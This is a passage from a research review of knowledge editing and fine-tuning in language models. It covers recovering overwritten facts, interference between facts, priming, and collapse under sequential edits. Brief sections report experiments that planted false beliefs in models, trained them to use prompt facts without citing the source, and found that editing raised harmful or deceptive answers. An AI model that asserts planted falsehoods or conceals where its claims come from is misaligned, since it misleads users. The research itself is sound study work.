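Other methods recover old behaviour without using any old answers. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered by size. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Youssef and colleagues in which deleting the largest components of an edited matrix moved the model back towards its original answers. That reverses every edit at once, including useful ones. To reverse only chosen edits, Jiang and colleagues instead shrink individual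 entries within the largest components. Their method needs the edited model and a list of the subjects and relations to restore, but not the original model.

### Recovering the old answer through the prompt

All these methods change the edited weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old answer could be recovered without changing them. Their method, MEMENTO, puts 16 learned vectors in front of the question. The model processes these vectors like tokens, but they needn't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only the vectors, so that the edited model gives the answers it gave before editing to 1,000 edited questions. The same vectors are then tested on 1,000 other edited facts.

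The team edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, MEMENTO restored the original model's top prediction for 80.07 per cent of the test facts, while masks trained for comparison averaged about 73 per cent. Recovery rates were 80 to 85 per cent for AlphaEdit, which Holmov and colleagues had left for future work. Vectors trained on models edited with one method also worked on models edited with the others.

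Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix of 16 ordinary text tokens. The prefix they found restored 49.0 per cent of the top predictions on average. Anyone who can type a prompt could use it, but finding it required access to the model's weights because the search relied on gradients.

The 80.07 per cent figure is how often the first predicted token matched the original model's, whether or not that token began a correct answer, so it doesn't mean that four-fifths of the old facts came back. A judge model found that the three unedited models gave the right answer in only 35.8 per cent of cases. Some of the matching tokens may therefore have begun wrong answers, or been words such as "the".

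Adding the learned vectors to the unedited models raised their accuracy to 55.1 per cent, so MEMENTO's success on edited models doesn't come only from undoing the edit. The vectors may help models retrieve facts they hold but seldom express. Or they may have taught the models the expected form of an answer, since the training questions came from the same collection as the test. Applying the vectors to questions about invented people, about whom the model can hold no facts, would show how much guessing contributes.

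Internal measurements give some support to the idea that the vectors counteract the edit. In MEMIT-edited models, the vectors reduced the edit's contribution at the edited layers by 64 to 87 per cent. With the vectors in place, the edited and unedited models' internal activity became nearly identical at the last layer. But the edit's contribution fell by similar amounts whether or not the old answer came back, so weakening the edit alone doesn't explain recovery. Baser and colleagues add that recovering an answer doesn't show that the old knowledge is intact at any particular place in the model.

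### Consequences of the edited fact

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied how editing a fact affects others that depend on it. Holmov and colleagues cite the paper as one of several studies in which edits failed to carry over to related facts, and argue that suppression explains the failure.

The explanation is plausible because a ROME edit is tied to the subject's name, here "Apple". A question like "Who runs the company that makes the iPhone?" doesn't contain that name, so it may trigger the edit weakly or not at all. If the old association is still in the weights, the model can then answer "Tim Cook".

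Suppression cannot fully explain why edits fail to spread to a new fact's consequences, because erasing the old fact would not teach the model those consequences. Even if an edit completely erased Cook's connection with Apple, the model would still have to learn that Ternus had joined the board. Holmov and colleagues also didn't test any consequences, so their experiment doesn't show whether edits spread less when the old fact is easier to recover.

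A model can also work out the consequences of a new fact while its weights still hold the old one. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, each time stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a false fact there that the training had never covered, so the training had not overwritten any true version in the weights.

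An answer counted as a success only if it relied on the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and to 86 per cent after 10,000. On questions about consequences, including rough numerical estimates, the model trained on 10,000 facts did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the particular fact, except when the questions concerned events after its cutoff. On those, it cited the prompt more often.

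Sutradhar and Roger also converted the activity in the model's middle layers into words and counted those related to falsehood, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt. In the specially trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. That model handled the consequences of false facts well and showed little internal sign of treating them as false, even though no training had replaced what its weights held about the facts in the test.

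The difference was larger when the experimenters pushed back, first asking the model whether it was sure and then telling it that authoritative sources disagreed. The model gave up the false fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact, but less often than the original model with the same prompt. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, narrowed the gap under push-back. That round optimised the model for almost the same behaviour the experiment measured, which Sutradhar and Roger warn makes their results harder to trust.

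### When recovery fails

If a method can recover the old fact without storing the answers itself, the fact was not erased. Evidence that old facts survive edits by ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit now comes from masks, changes to matrix components and learned prefixes, and covers several model families. This evidence is strong for most of the edits tested, but those edits were nearly all to simple facts, in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

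A failed recovery is much harder to interpret than a successful one, because the method may be at fault. Using text alone, Baser and colleagues restored about half of the original top predictions, and a tester with no other tool might have concluded that editing had erased the remaining facts. Learned vectors raised the rate to four-fifths on the same edited models. The rate also depended on the number of vectors. For Llama 3 edited with MEMIT, one vector recovered 57 per cent of the top predictions, 16 recovered 84 per cent and 64 recovered only 58 per cent, although the model stored the same facts in all three tests.

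Comparing the corrected model with one that had never learned the old fact would give better evidence of erasure. If the old fact were gone, prompts, probes and masks should recover it no more often from the corrected model than from the other model, and retraining should restore it no faster. Some of French's networks quickly relearned what they seemed to have lost, so comparing relearning speed might reveal traces that questioning the model would not.

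How much it matters whether the old fact is erased or only suppressed depends on the correction. The name of Apple's former chief executive should stay in the weights, along with when that person held the job. But a developer who edits a model to remove someone's private address needs the address to be unrecoverable, so suppression is not enough if the address returns after 16 tokens of text.

None of these recovery studies tested synthetic documents or ordinary fine-tuning. Training on synthetic documents produced the most robust new beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, but they challenged only the new fact and didn't search the weights for the old one. One model used the false law of gravity and then identified it as false, which suggests that a search would find at least some of the old facts.

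## What other knowledge is damaged when a fact is overwritten?

In the earlier matrix example, the smallest change that corrected the answer for Apple's chief executive also altered the answer for Microsoft, because the two keys overlapped. A small calculation shows why replacing a fact might do more of this damage than adding one.

Suppose a memory consists of two numbers, w, and answers yes-or-no questions. It multiplies w by a question's key, entry by entry, and adds the results. A positive total means yes and a negative one means no. The first question's key is k1 = (1, 0) and the second's is k2 = (0.6, 0.8). If w is (1, 0.5), both totals are +1, so both answers are yes.

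The smallest change to w that corrects the first answer to −1, found with the unweighted update formula given earlier, is (−2, 0), so w becomes (−1, 0.5). The second total is then −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which flips the second answer from yes to no, although the correction was only about the first.

| Case | w before | Change to w | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict a stored fact | (1, 0.5) | (−2, 0) | +1 to −1 | +1 to −0.2 |
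| Add a new fact | (0, 1.25) | (−1, 0) | 0 to −1 | +1 to +0.4 |
| Contradict, but protect the second fact | (1, 0.5) | (−2, 1.5) | +1 to −1 | +1 to +1 |

In the first two cases, the second total moves 0.6 times as much as the first because the overlap between the keys is 0.6. A contradiction has to move the first total twice as far as a new fact does, so it does twice the damage. A larger change (of length 2.5 instead of 2) can correct the first fact and leave the second total unchanged, but it could disturb a third fact. This example illustrates interference but proves nothing about transformers, which have many layers and whose keys also shift during training.

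### Contradictions in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Clemente and colleagues compared the effects of training a model on new facts and on contradictions. They first trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts. After further training on 1,000 facts that contradicted nothing, the model still answered about 93 per cent of the original 2,000 correctly. In another experiment, the model learned both sets and then statements contradicting 10, 100 or all 1,000 facts in the second set. Its accuracy on the first 2,000 facts collapsed, even though none of the contradictions concerned them.

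The team also tested whether leaving heavily used neurons (individual units in the network's layers) unchanged would limit the damage. They ranked neurons by the size of their gradients during earlier training, then froze all but a chosen group. This helped with new facts, and training only little-used neurons kept accuracy on the old facts above 98 per cent. The table shows the results for contradictions. Each cell gives the percentage of the 2,000 unrelated facts the model still answered correctly, followed in brackets by the percentage of contradictions it learned.

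| Neurons trained | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 (100.0) | 23.8 (99.8) | 18.2 (99.1) |
| 8,000 with the largest gradients on the new statements | 59.6 (98.8) | 54.2 (96.9) | 19.9 (99.6) |
| 8,000 least used | 90.9 (2.0) | 43.3 (5.9) | 21.8 (28.3) |
| 20,000 least used | 73.5 (75.2) | 31.7 (58.6) | 7.7 (99.6) |

The paper's summary says that accuracy fell below 60 per cent after 10 to 100 contradictions. This is roughly true of the selective methods, but ordinary fine-tuning did far worse. Leaving the heavily used neurons unchanged preserved old facts mainly when the model failed to learn the contradictions, and even then not always. When training changed only 8,000 little-used neurons, the model learned about 6 of 100 contradictions and still lost more than half of the unrelated facts.

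The comparison is fairest with 1,000 statements, where accuracy was 93 per cent after training on new facts and 18 per cent after training on contradictions. Clemente and colleagues did not test training on 10 or 100 new facts. Some of the damage from 10 contradictions may therefore come from training a small model on ten sentences until it memorises them, whatever they state.

Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictions as to learn new facts. O'Neill and colleagues point out that forgetting increases the further an update moves the weights. But LoRA runs with the same settings for both kinds of fact showed a similar contrast, even though the models learned the contradictions less well. GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed the same pattern.

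Clemente and colleagues built a contradiction detector that was 94.7 per cent accurate on a pretrained GPT-2, and 99.5 per cent accurate when the model had just learned the familiar facts by fine-tuning. A version that used only the model's output probabilities was 98.3 per cent accurate on the pretrained model. The novel statements contained invented names, which probably made them easier to recognise.

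A developer could use such a detector to filter contradictions out of the training data, but that would filter out every correction too. Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping the old fact and adding context to the new one, but they did not test whether this does less damage than overwriting. For Apple, that could mean training on "Tim Cook led Apple until 1 September 2026, when John Ternus took over".

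### Errors among linked facts

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied larger and newer models to find out which facts are damaged most. They built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts about roughly 100,000 people, places and things, and checked each fact against the public database Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they share an entity, so "Paris is the capital of France" is linked to every other fact about France.

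In the main experiments, they replaced one fact at a time with a false one, for instance making Lyon the capital of France. They then asked about facts between one and five links away, and measured

flip rate = facts that became wrong / facts the model answered correctly before

The training set for each update had 150 questions about the false fact, plus 400 about distant facts and 100 on other subjects to protect the model's other knowledge. Even so, errors appeared at all five distances, and the pooled flip rate was 37.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-2B, 52.4 for Qwen3.5-9B, 33.6 for Qwen3.6-27B and 21.3 for Gemma-4-31B.

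In all four models, facts flipped more often when more facts in the network pointed to their answer, which is how the study measures popularity. The United States has the most facts pointing to it. The finding that well-known facts are harder to override from the prompt uses a different measure of popularity, so the two results may not conflict. A place can be obscure even if it is in the United States. A model that doesn't know where a place is may also guess a common answer and be right by chance, and such an answer should be easy to change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of a fact, such as how common its relation is, may contribute to the effect.

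Confusion between similar names explains few of the errors. When the updated and tested entities had nearly identical names, 63.5 per cent of facts flipped, but such pairs made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

The paper's title refers to a second claim, that updating a popular fact spreads more errors to other facts, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. In a later test on that model, updates to the least popular facts had the highest average flip rate, at 85.1 per cent compared with 80.5 per cent for the most popular.

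### Anchoring popular facts

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PopAnchor, penalises changes to the model's answers on a small set of popular facts, called anchors:

loss = loss on the update + 0.1 × sum over anchors of KL(original model, updated model)

KL is the divergence used in context distillation. The anchors come from parts of the network with no path to the facts near the update. The table compares popular anchors with random and rare ones, using 100 anchors each time. The first row shows the average effect of a single update, and the other rows show the effect of 100 updates made together from two public sets of false facts.

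| Test and model | No anchors | Popular | Random | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTPROP, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 86.3 |
| CounterFact, Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 55.7 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 69.8 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Gemma-4-31B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 35.1 | 17.5 |

Popular anchors gave the lowest flip rate in every row, and as few as five popular anchors reduced errors on FACTPROP. But in three of the five rows, more than half of the tested facts still flipped with popular anchors. Rare anchors also did better than random ones in three rows, which is odd if popularity makes an anchor useful. The first row is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where Qwen3.5-9B had a flip rate of 52.4 per cent without any anchors. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

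### Does the damage reach everything?

Clemente and colleagues found damage in facts unrelated to the update. Zhang and colleagues describe errors that spread between linked facts. They also included 50 unrelated questions and write that stable performance on these would rule out a general collapse of the model, but they report no score for them.

Their other results look more like broad damage. Without anchors, the flip rate for Qwen3.5-9B on FACTPROP fell only from 79.6 per cent at two links to 74.6 per cent at five. In three of the four tests with 100 updates, more than three-quarters of the tested facts flipped, although none shared an entity with an update. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their descriptions suggest.

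Size alone doesn't protect a model. Zhang and colleagues say their smallest model resisted long-range errors best, but its pooled flip rate was the second highest of the four models. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model had the lowest rate, though it also comes from a different model family.

Clemente and colleagues mixed no other data into their updates. More than three-quarters of Zhang and colleagues' training questions were about something else, but errors were still widespread. Clemente and colleagues also tested facts that the model had just learned by fine-tuning, which may be more fragile than the facts from original training that Zhang and colleagues tested.

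The choice of measure may matter even more. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained single false facts into Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in the FACTPROP study, and saw no clear loss of knowledge, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a third of the tested facts flipped in the same model. A flip rate counts only answers that go from right to wrong, so it includes answers that any further training might have changed. An average score can understate the damage because gains can hide losses, as they did when Öncel and colleagues continued training Llama-3.1-8B. Training Qwen3.6-27B on the 500 other questions alone would help show how many of the flips the false fact caused.

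### Hallucination after learning unfamiliar facts

A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether teaching a model unfamiliar facts makes it hallucinate about facts it already knows. They asked PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of facts that were the same size but contained different shares of unknown facts.

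The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. The formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model answered 95.6 per cent of questions about well-known facts correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. The effect also extended to kinds of fact missing from the training set, so training on where places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

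Stopping training early avoided most of the harm because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then, so this doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them. Replacing the unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know" also helped. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered then stayed at 61.8 per cent however long training lasted, but it answered fewer than three-fifths of all the questions.

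One proposed explanation is that such training teaches a model to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against another, interference of the kind in the small calculation. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B to match invented places with real countries. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random codes. The training was otherwise identical, so if the model were only learning to give unsupported answers, both sets should have done similar harm.

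Kaplan and colleagues found that giving a million invented places plausible names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while giving them codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 places, they also tried names in which codes replaced one or two pieces. The model forgot more when its internal activity for the invented names was closer to its activity for real cities, with losses ranging from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for full names.

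Their mathematical account treats the model as one large memory of keys and answers. The risk that training makes the model forget an old fact rises with

η√(S/d) / m

Here η is the learning rate, S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and every new key, d is the dimension of a key, and m is the old answer's lead over its nearest competitor. Kaplan and colleagues use this to predict which facts are at greater risk, not exactly how many the model will lose.

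These results limit what we can conclude from the 93 per cent that GPT-2 small retained after learning new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, learning 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on known ones by about 15 points, and the damage from plausible names grew with the number of names. The difference between a new fact and a contradiction is also less clear than in the calculation, where the memory held nothing for the new question. When asked where a place called Benedict was, Gekhman and colleagues' model gave answers such as Louisiana, so training it on the right answer, Hubbard County, also had to replace a guess.

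Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with a method similar to PopAnchor. They penalised changes in the model's probabilities relative to a copy saved early in training, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Neither penalising changes to the weights themselves nor using LoRA helped much.

Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned just 1 per cent of the new ones. Zhang and colleagues changed only two of the attention matrices in each layer. Inserting a false fact into those matrices may have required a broader change than usual, which could partly explain the high flip rates they reported, though neither group tested this.

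### New facts that leak into other answers

An update can also make a model give the new answer where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. They mixed the texts into ordinary training one at a time. One text described an imaginary world in which people associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, PaLM 2 also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

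The team calls this priming and measures it as

priming = average of P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

The average covers openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". Openings on other themes showed much less priming.

The best predictor of priming was how unlikely the model had found the keyword in the text before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and rare above that. The relationship appeared after the model had seen a text only three times, even with 19 batches of other data between showings. It was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead. These results suggest that corrections are especially likely to cause priming, because the model usually gives most of the probability to the old answer and little to the new one. For example, a model that had given "John Ternus" a very low probability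 might start naming him as the head of other companies.

Sun and colleagues reduced priming in two ways. In one, they rewrote the text so that it led up to the surprising word in smaller steps, which cut the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. An article on the Apple handover, for example, might describe Ternus's career at the company before naming him as its new leader. In the other, they discarded the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by 96 per cent while the model still learned the text. The team could not explain why this works, or why surprising words cause priming.

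### Damage that can be reversed

Some of the damaged knowledge may be suppressed rather than erased. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its accuracy on old facts whose answers began differently. Accuracy on the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. When the new facts were random details about invented people, accuracy on the old facts recovered as training continued, without rehearsal of those facts, and then slowly declined again. It never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers.

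Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to what the keys share, like the 0.6 in the small calculation. If all the new answers lie in one group, training pushes every fact in the same direction, towards that group. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers now outscore the old ones. To test this, the team removed the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts with both kinds of training data, but it also made the model worse at recalling the new facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

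A FACTPROP update is an extreme case of concentrated answers, because all 150 of its target questions have the same answer. Some of the flipped facts may therefore be recoverable in the same way. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Clemente and colleagues tried to recover the facts their models stopped giving.

### Changes in behaviour

Overwriting a fact can also affect how a model behaves. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained false versions of 12 recent events into Qwen3.6-27B, then asked unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive tendencies. Every resulting model stated the false version it had learned. The more strongly a probe of a model's internal activity still favoured the true version, the more often its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned (correlation 0.96 on one of two question sets).

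One version of the training text came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the outcome was true. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, though neither contained openly harmful material and a safety filter flagged almost none of the text.

In each case, the model had favoured the true version before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true correction could have the same effect, because a model that still holds the old fact cannot distinguish the correction from a falsehood. They did not train any model on a true correction to an outdated fact, such as the news of Apple's handover.

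## What happens when corrections are trained in one after another?

Corrections seldom arrive all at once. If a developer trains a model on Apple's handover this month and another company's next month, the second round starts from weights that the first has already changed. Training on both corrections together can give a different result, because the procedure then has to find weights that fit both.

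In the earlier calculation with a two-number memory, correcting the first answer to −1 also moved the second from +1 to −0.2. Suppose a developer notices the damage and restores the second answer to +1, again with the smallest possible change.

| Step | w | First total (should be −1) | Second total (should be +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | (1, 0.5) | +1 | +1 |
| After correcting the first answer | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | −0.2 |
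| After then restoring the second | (−0.28, 1.46) | −0.28 | +1 |
| Both in one batch | (−1, 2) | −1 | +1 |

The repair undoes more than a third of the first correction, although one set of weights, (−1, 2), satisfies both. The second step does not reach those weights because its formula contains only the second question. Alternating the two steps would gradually approach them, which is one reason why rehearsing old facts during new training helps.

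### Twenty facts, one at a time

O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another, and merged each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. Most of the facts contradicted general knowledge, such as the claim that a certain metal melts when cooled. Even under lenient marking, the original model answered only 4 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 91 per cent when it had the relevant fact in its prompt.

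After training on the twentieth fact, the model answered questions about the first nineteen, which were marked strictly. It got 1 per cent right when each fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46 per cent when each had come with 24 varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent. Varied examples made a large difference both times, but the model still failed most questions about facts it had recently learned.

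Context distillation's results fell between those of the other methods. With the same varied prompts, the model kept 13 per cent accuracy on earlier facts when it was trained on answers written by the teacher. Training it on its own answers raised this to 27 per cent with the usual KL formula and 31 per cent with the reversed one. The teacher in this comparison was the model as it stood before each new fact, so it carried any damage from earlier rounds, which may have lowered distillation's accuracy.

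O'Neill and colleagues also compared 15 combinations of data, training method and type of weight update. Models that could recite a fact but not use it after one round of training tended to retain less after twenty rounds (rank correlation −0.68).

### The effect of later training

Those results don't show whether varied examples make a fact more durable or make later training less destructive. To separate the two effects, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, choosing the type of data for each stage independently. They repeated this with 24 first facts and three random seeds. The table gives the percentage strict accuracy on the first fact after both stages.

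| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first fact by an average of 37.6 points. Varying the first fact's own examples changed its retention by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If real corrections behave the same way, training on varied examples of Apple's handover would help the model use the fact but do little to help the model retain it, which would depend on how the developer trains the next ten corrections.

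Varied examples may protect earlier facts partly because they move the weights less. O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the updates, and 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on different sentences. Repeating the experiment with updates of equal size would show how much of the 37.6 points remains.

Another possible cause is overlap between successive LoRA additions. Each addition BA responds to an input only through the matrix A, so O-LoRA adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the rows of each new A towards right angles with the rows of earlier ones. In three matched runs, the penalty cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

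However, there was little overlap to remove. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional internal activity would overlap by about 0.006, and the additions' overlap was already close to that. The result doesn't rule out interference between facts, because one question can activate several additions even when they respond to different directions.

### What remains of a forgotten fact

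To see whether forgotten facts had left any trace, O'Neill and colleagues tracked L, the log-probability of one standard sentence stating each fact, and calculated

share retained = (L now − L originally) / (L just after training − L originally)

They then picked out the 54 cases across three runs in which the model failed every question about a fact after twenty rounds of repeated statements. In the median case, 69 per cent of the gain in likelihood had survived, even though the model could no longer answer the questions.

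Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (68.8 per cent) contained something from a fact trained later. The paper's main text says they gave the newest fact, but the appendix says only a later one. In the Apple example, this would be like the model naming the new head of another company because that correction was more recent.

This looks more like lost access than lost storage, but the evidence is indirect. O'Neill and colleagues measured only one sentence per fact and did not try to recover the answers. Others have tried this for edited facts, using masks and learned prefixes. Training on many similar sentences might also make any sentence of that kind more likely. Running the same measurement on invented statements the model had never seen would show how much of the 69 per cent is specific to the forgotten fact.

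The sequence also damaged the model more broadly. After twenty rounds with varied examples, the gentler procedure, accuracy on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent, a large loss for twenty facts. Accuracy in using a new fact given in the prompt fell somewhat, from 83.3 to 73.9 per cent. With the twenty trained facts back in the prompt, the model answered 77.4 per cent of the harder questions about them correctly, so it had not simply lost the ability to reason about such facts. O'Neill and colleagues say they cannot tell whether general damage explains some of the forgetting.

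O'Neill and colleagues' corrections were invented, which may have made them more harmful. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that edits contradicting much of what a model knows cause unrealistic failures. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on false versions of facts whose subject and original answer often appear together in Wikipedia articles, the model answered only 17.86 per cent of questions about related facts correctly. The consequences of a real change are consistent with one another, so a sequence of real corrections may do less harm.

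### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

Earlier work on knowledge editing used much longer sequences. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with one CounterFact statement after another. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, while the model slowly lost earlier edits and became worse at ordinary language tasks. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits and fail the language tasks, and new edits soon stopped working.

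Gupta and colleagues called these "disabling edits." A disabling edit did the same harm when it was the first edit to a fresh model, and it moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did. ROME's sudden collapse therefore came from editing particular facts, whereas the slow decline came from accumulated changes. Models edited with MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as those edited with ROME, and they lasted for some 1,400 edits before collapsing. The edit at which they collapsed did not make a fresh model collapse.

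A short test can miss this kind of collapse. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in a test on GPT-J, ROME had lost every earlier edit by the 25th, while MEMIT had lost none. But in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and even AlphaEdit failed in Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. When they applied the edits as one batch, editing still worked with 10,000.

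Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to how far the weights can drift. MEMIT's formula protects a sample of the original keys but not the keys of earlier edits, so in the worst case the drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that also protect earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, reduce this worst case to logarithmic growth. When the edits are made as a batch, the drift stays below a fixed limit. These limits assume that keys and corrections stay a reasonable size, which fails when a model is close to collapse.

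Other papers suggest further causes. AlphaEdit's protection is only approximate, so it lets through small disturbances. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites evidence that these add up over successive edits. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), sequential edits mainly disturb directions in the weights associated with general abilities, which would explain why models lose language skills as well as facts.

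Liu and colleagues' remedy makes single edits add up to the batch solution. Rearranged, their update is

W' = W + λ(v − Wk)k^T A^(−1)

Here k and v are the new fact's key and target value, both taken from the original model, and λ sets how strongly to enforce the edits. A is a running weighted sum of kk^T over the protected old keys and every edit so far, including the new one. The developer has to store A but not the earlier facts. The result exactly matches making all the edits in one batch only when the method edits one layer, or several layers independently.

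With this update added to MEMIT, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 98.8 per cent of edited CounterFact prompts after 1,000 single edits and 91.3 per cent after 10,000. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. But the model kept its original answers to just 11.3 per cent of prompts outside the edits after 1,000 edits and 8.8 per cent after 10,000, although Liu and colleagues describe performance as high on all their measures. On zsRE, the figures were 38.2 and 37.2 per cent. The method prevented a collapse, but most of the damage to other facts happened within the first 1,000 edits.

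### Half a million real changes

The tests so far used false facts or public question sets that predate the models. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, WikiBigEdit, from real changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 questions and answers, divided into eight successive periods. Not all of the updates are corrections, because the set includes newly added facts as well as changed ones, and the models already answered about 18 per cent of the questions correctly.

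In tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and a revised version of ROME collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps an edited copy of some weights and selects either the copy or the original for each question, avoided collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had drifted back to that of the unedited model.

Retrieval did far better. The team stored every question and answer outside the model and added the two closest matches to the prompt. As expected, accuracy on the original questions was nearly perfect, since the store contained those exact questions with their answers. Accuracy on reworded questions, a fairer measure, was 78.64 per cent. Retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer.

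But as the store filled up, the search returned more irrelevant entries, and accuracy on reworded questions about older updates declined. Questions that required combining two updates hardly improved, because the search found both facts only 10 per cent of the time. For example, the store might hold one entry on who runs Apple and another on where that person studied. A question about where Apple's chief executive studied doesn't include the person's name, so the search can miss the second entry.

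Ordinary LoRA training matched or beat the specialised editors without slowing the model down. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined, in places to below the original model's accuracy. Blending each period's LoRA weights into the earlier ones with a mixing weight of 0.25 slowed learning at first but largely prevented forgetting. The comparison favours LoRA in one respect, because it trained on each period's facts together, in ten passes. Over the whole test, the model therefore went through eight large rounds of training rather than half a million small ones.

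### Editors for very long sequences

Several editing methods reportedly now withstand sequences of this length. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their method, StableEdit, on 500,000 updates from WikiBigEdit and 2 million from UltraEditBench. StableEdit processes 100 facts at a time, so these runs changed the weights 5,000 and 20,000 times. The number of facts alone is a poor measure of a sequence's length, since Liu and colleagues' 10,000 single edits changed the weights twice as many times as the WikiBigEdit run, with a fiftieth of the facts.

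StableEdit and its closest predecessors rescale the internal activity and gradients behind each update, using averages collected over all earlier edits:

rescaled value = (value − running mean) / running standard deviation

Subtracting the mean removes the part of the update that all the facts share, so different updates interfere less. The averages also become more reliable as edits accumulate. Ma and colleagues found that later edits worked better after a long run of earlier ones than when the same edits came first. Gupta and colleagues saw the reverse with ROME.

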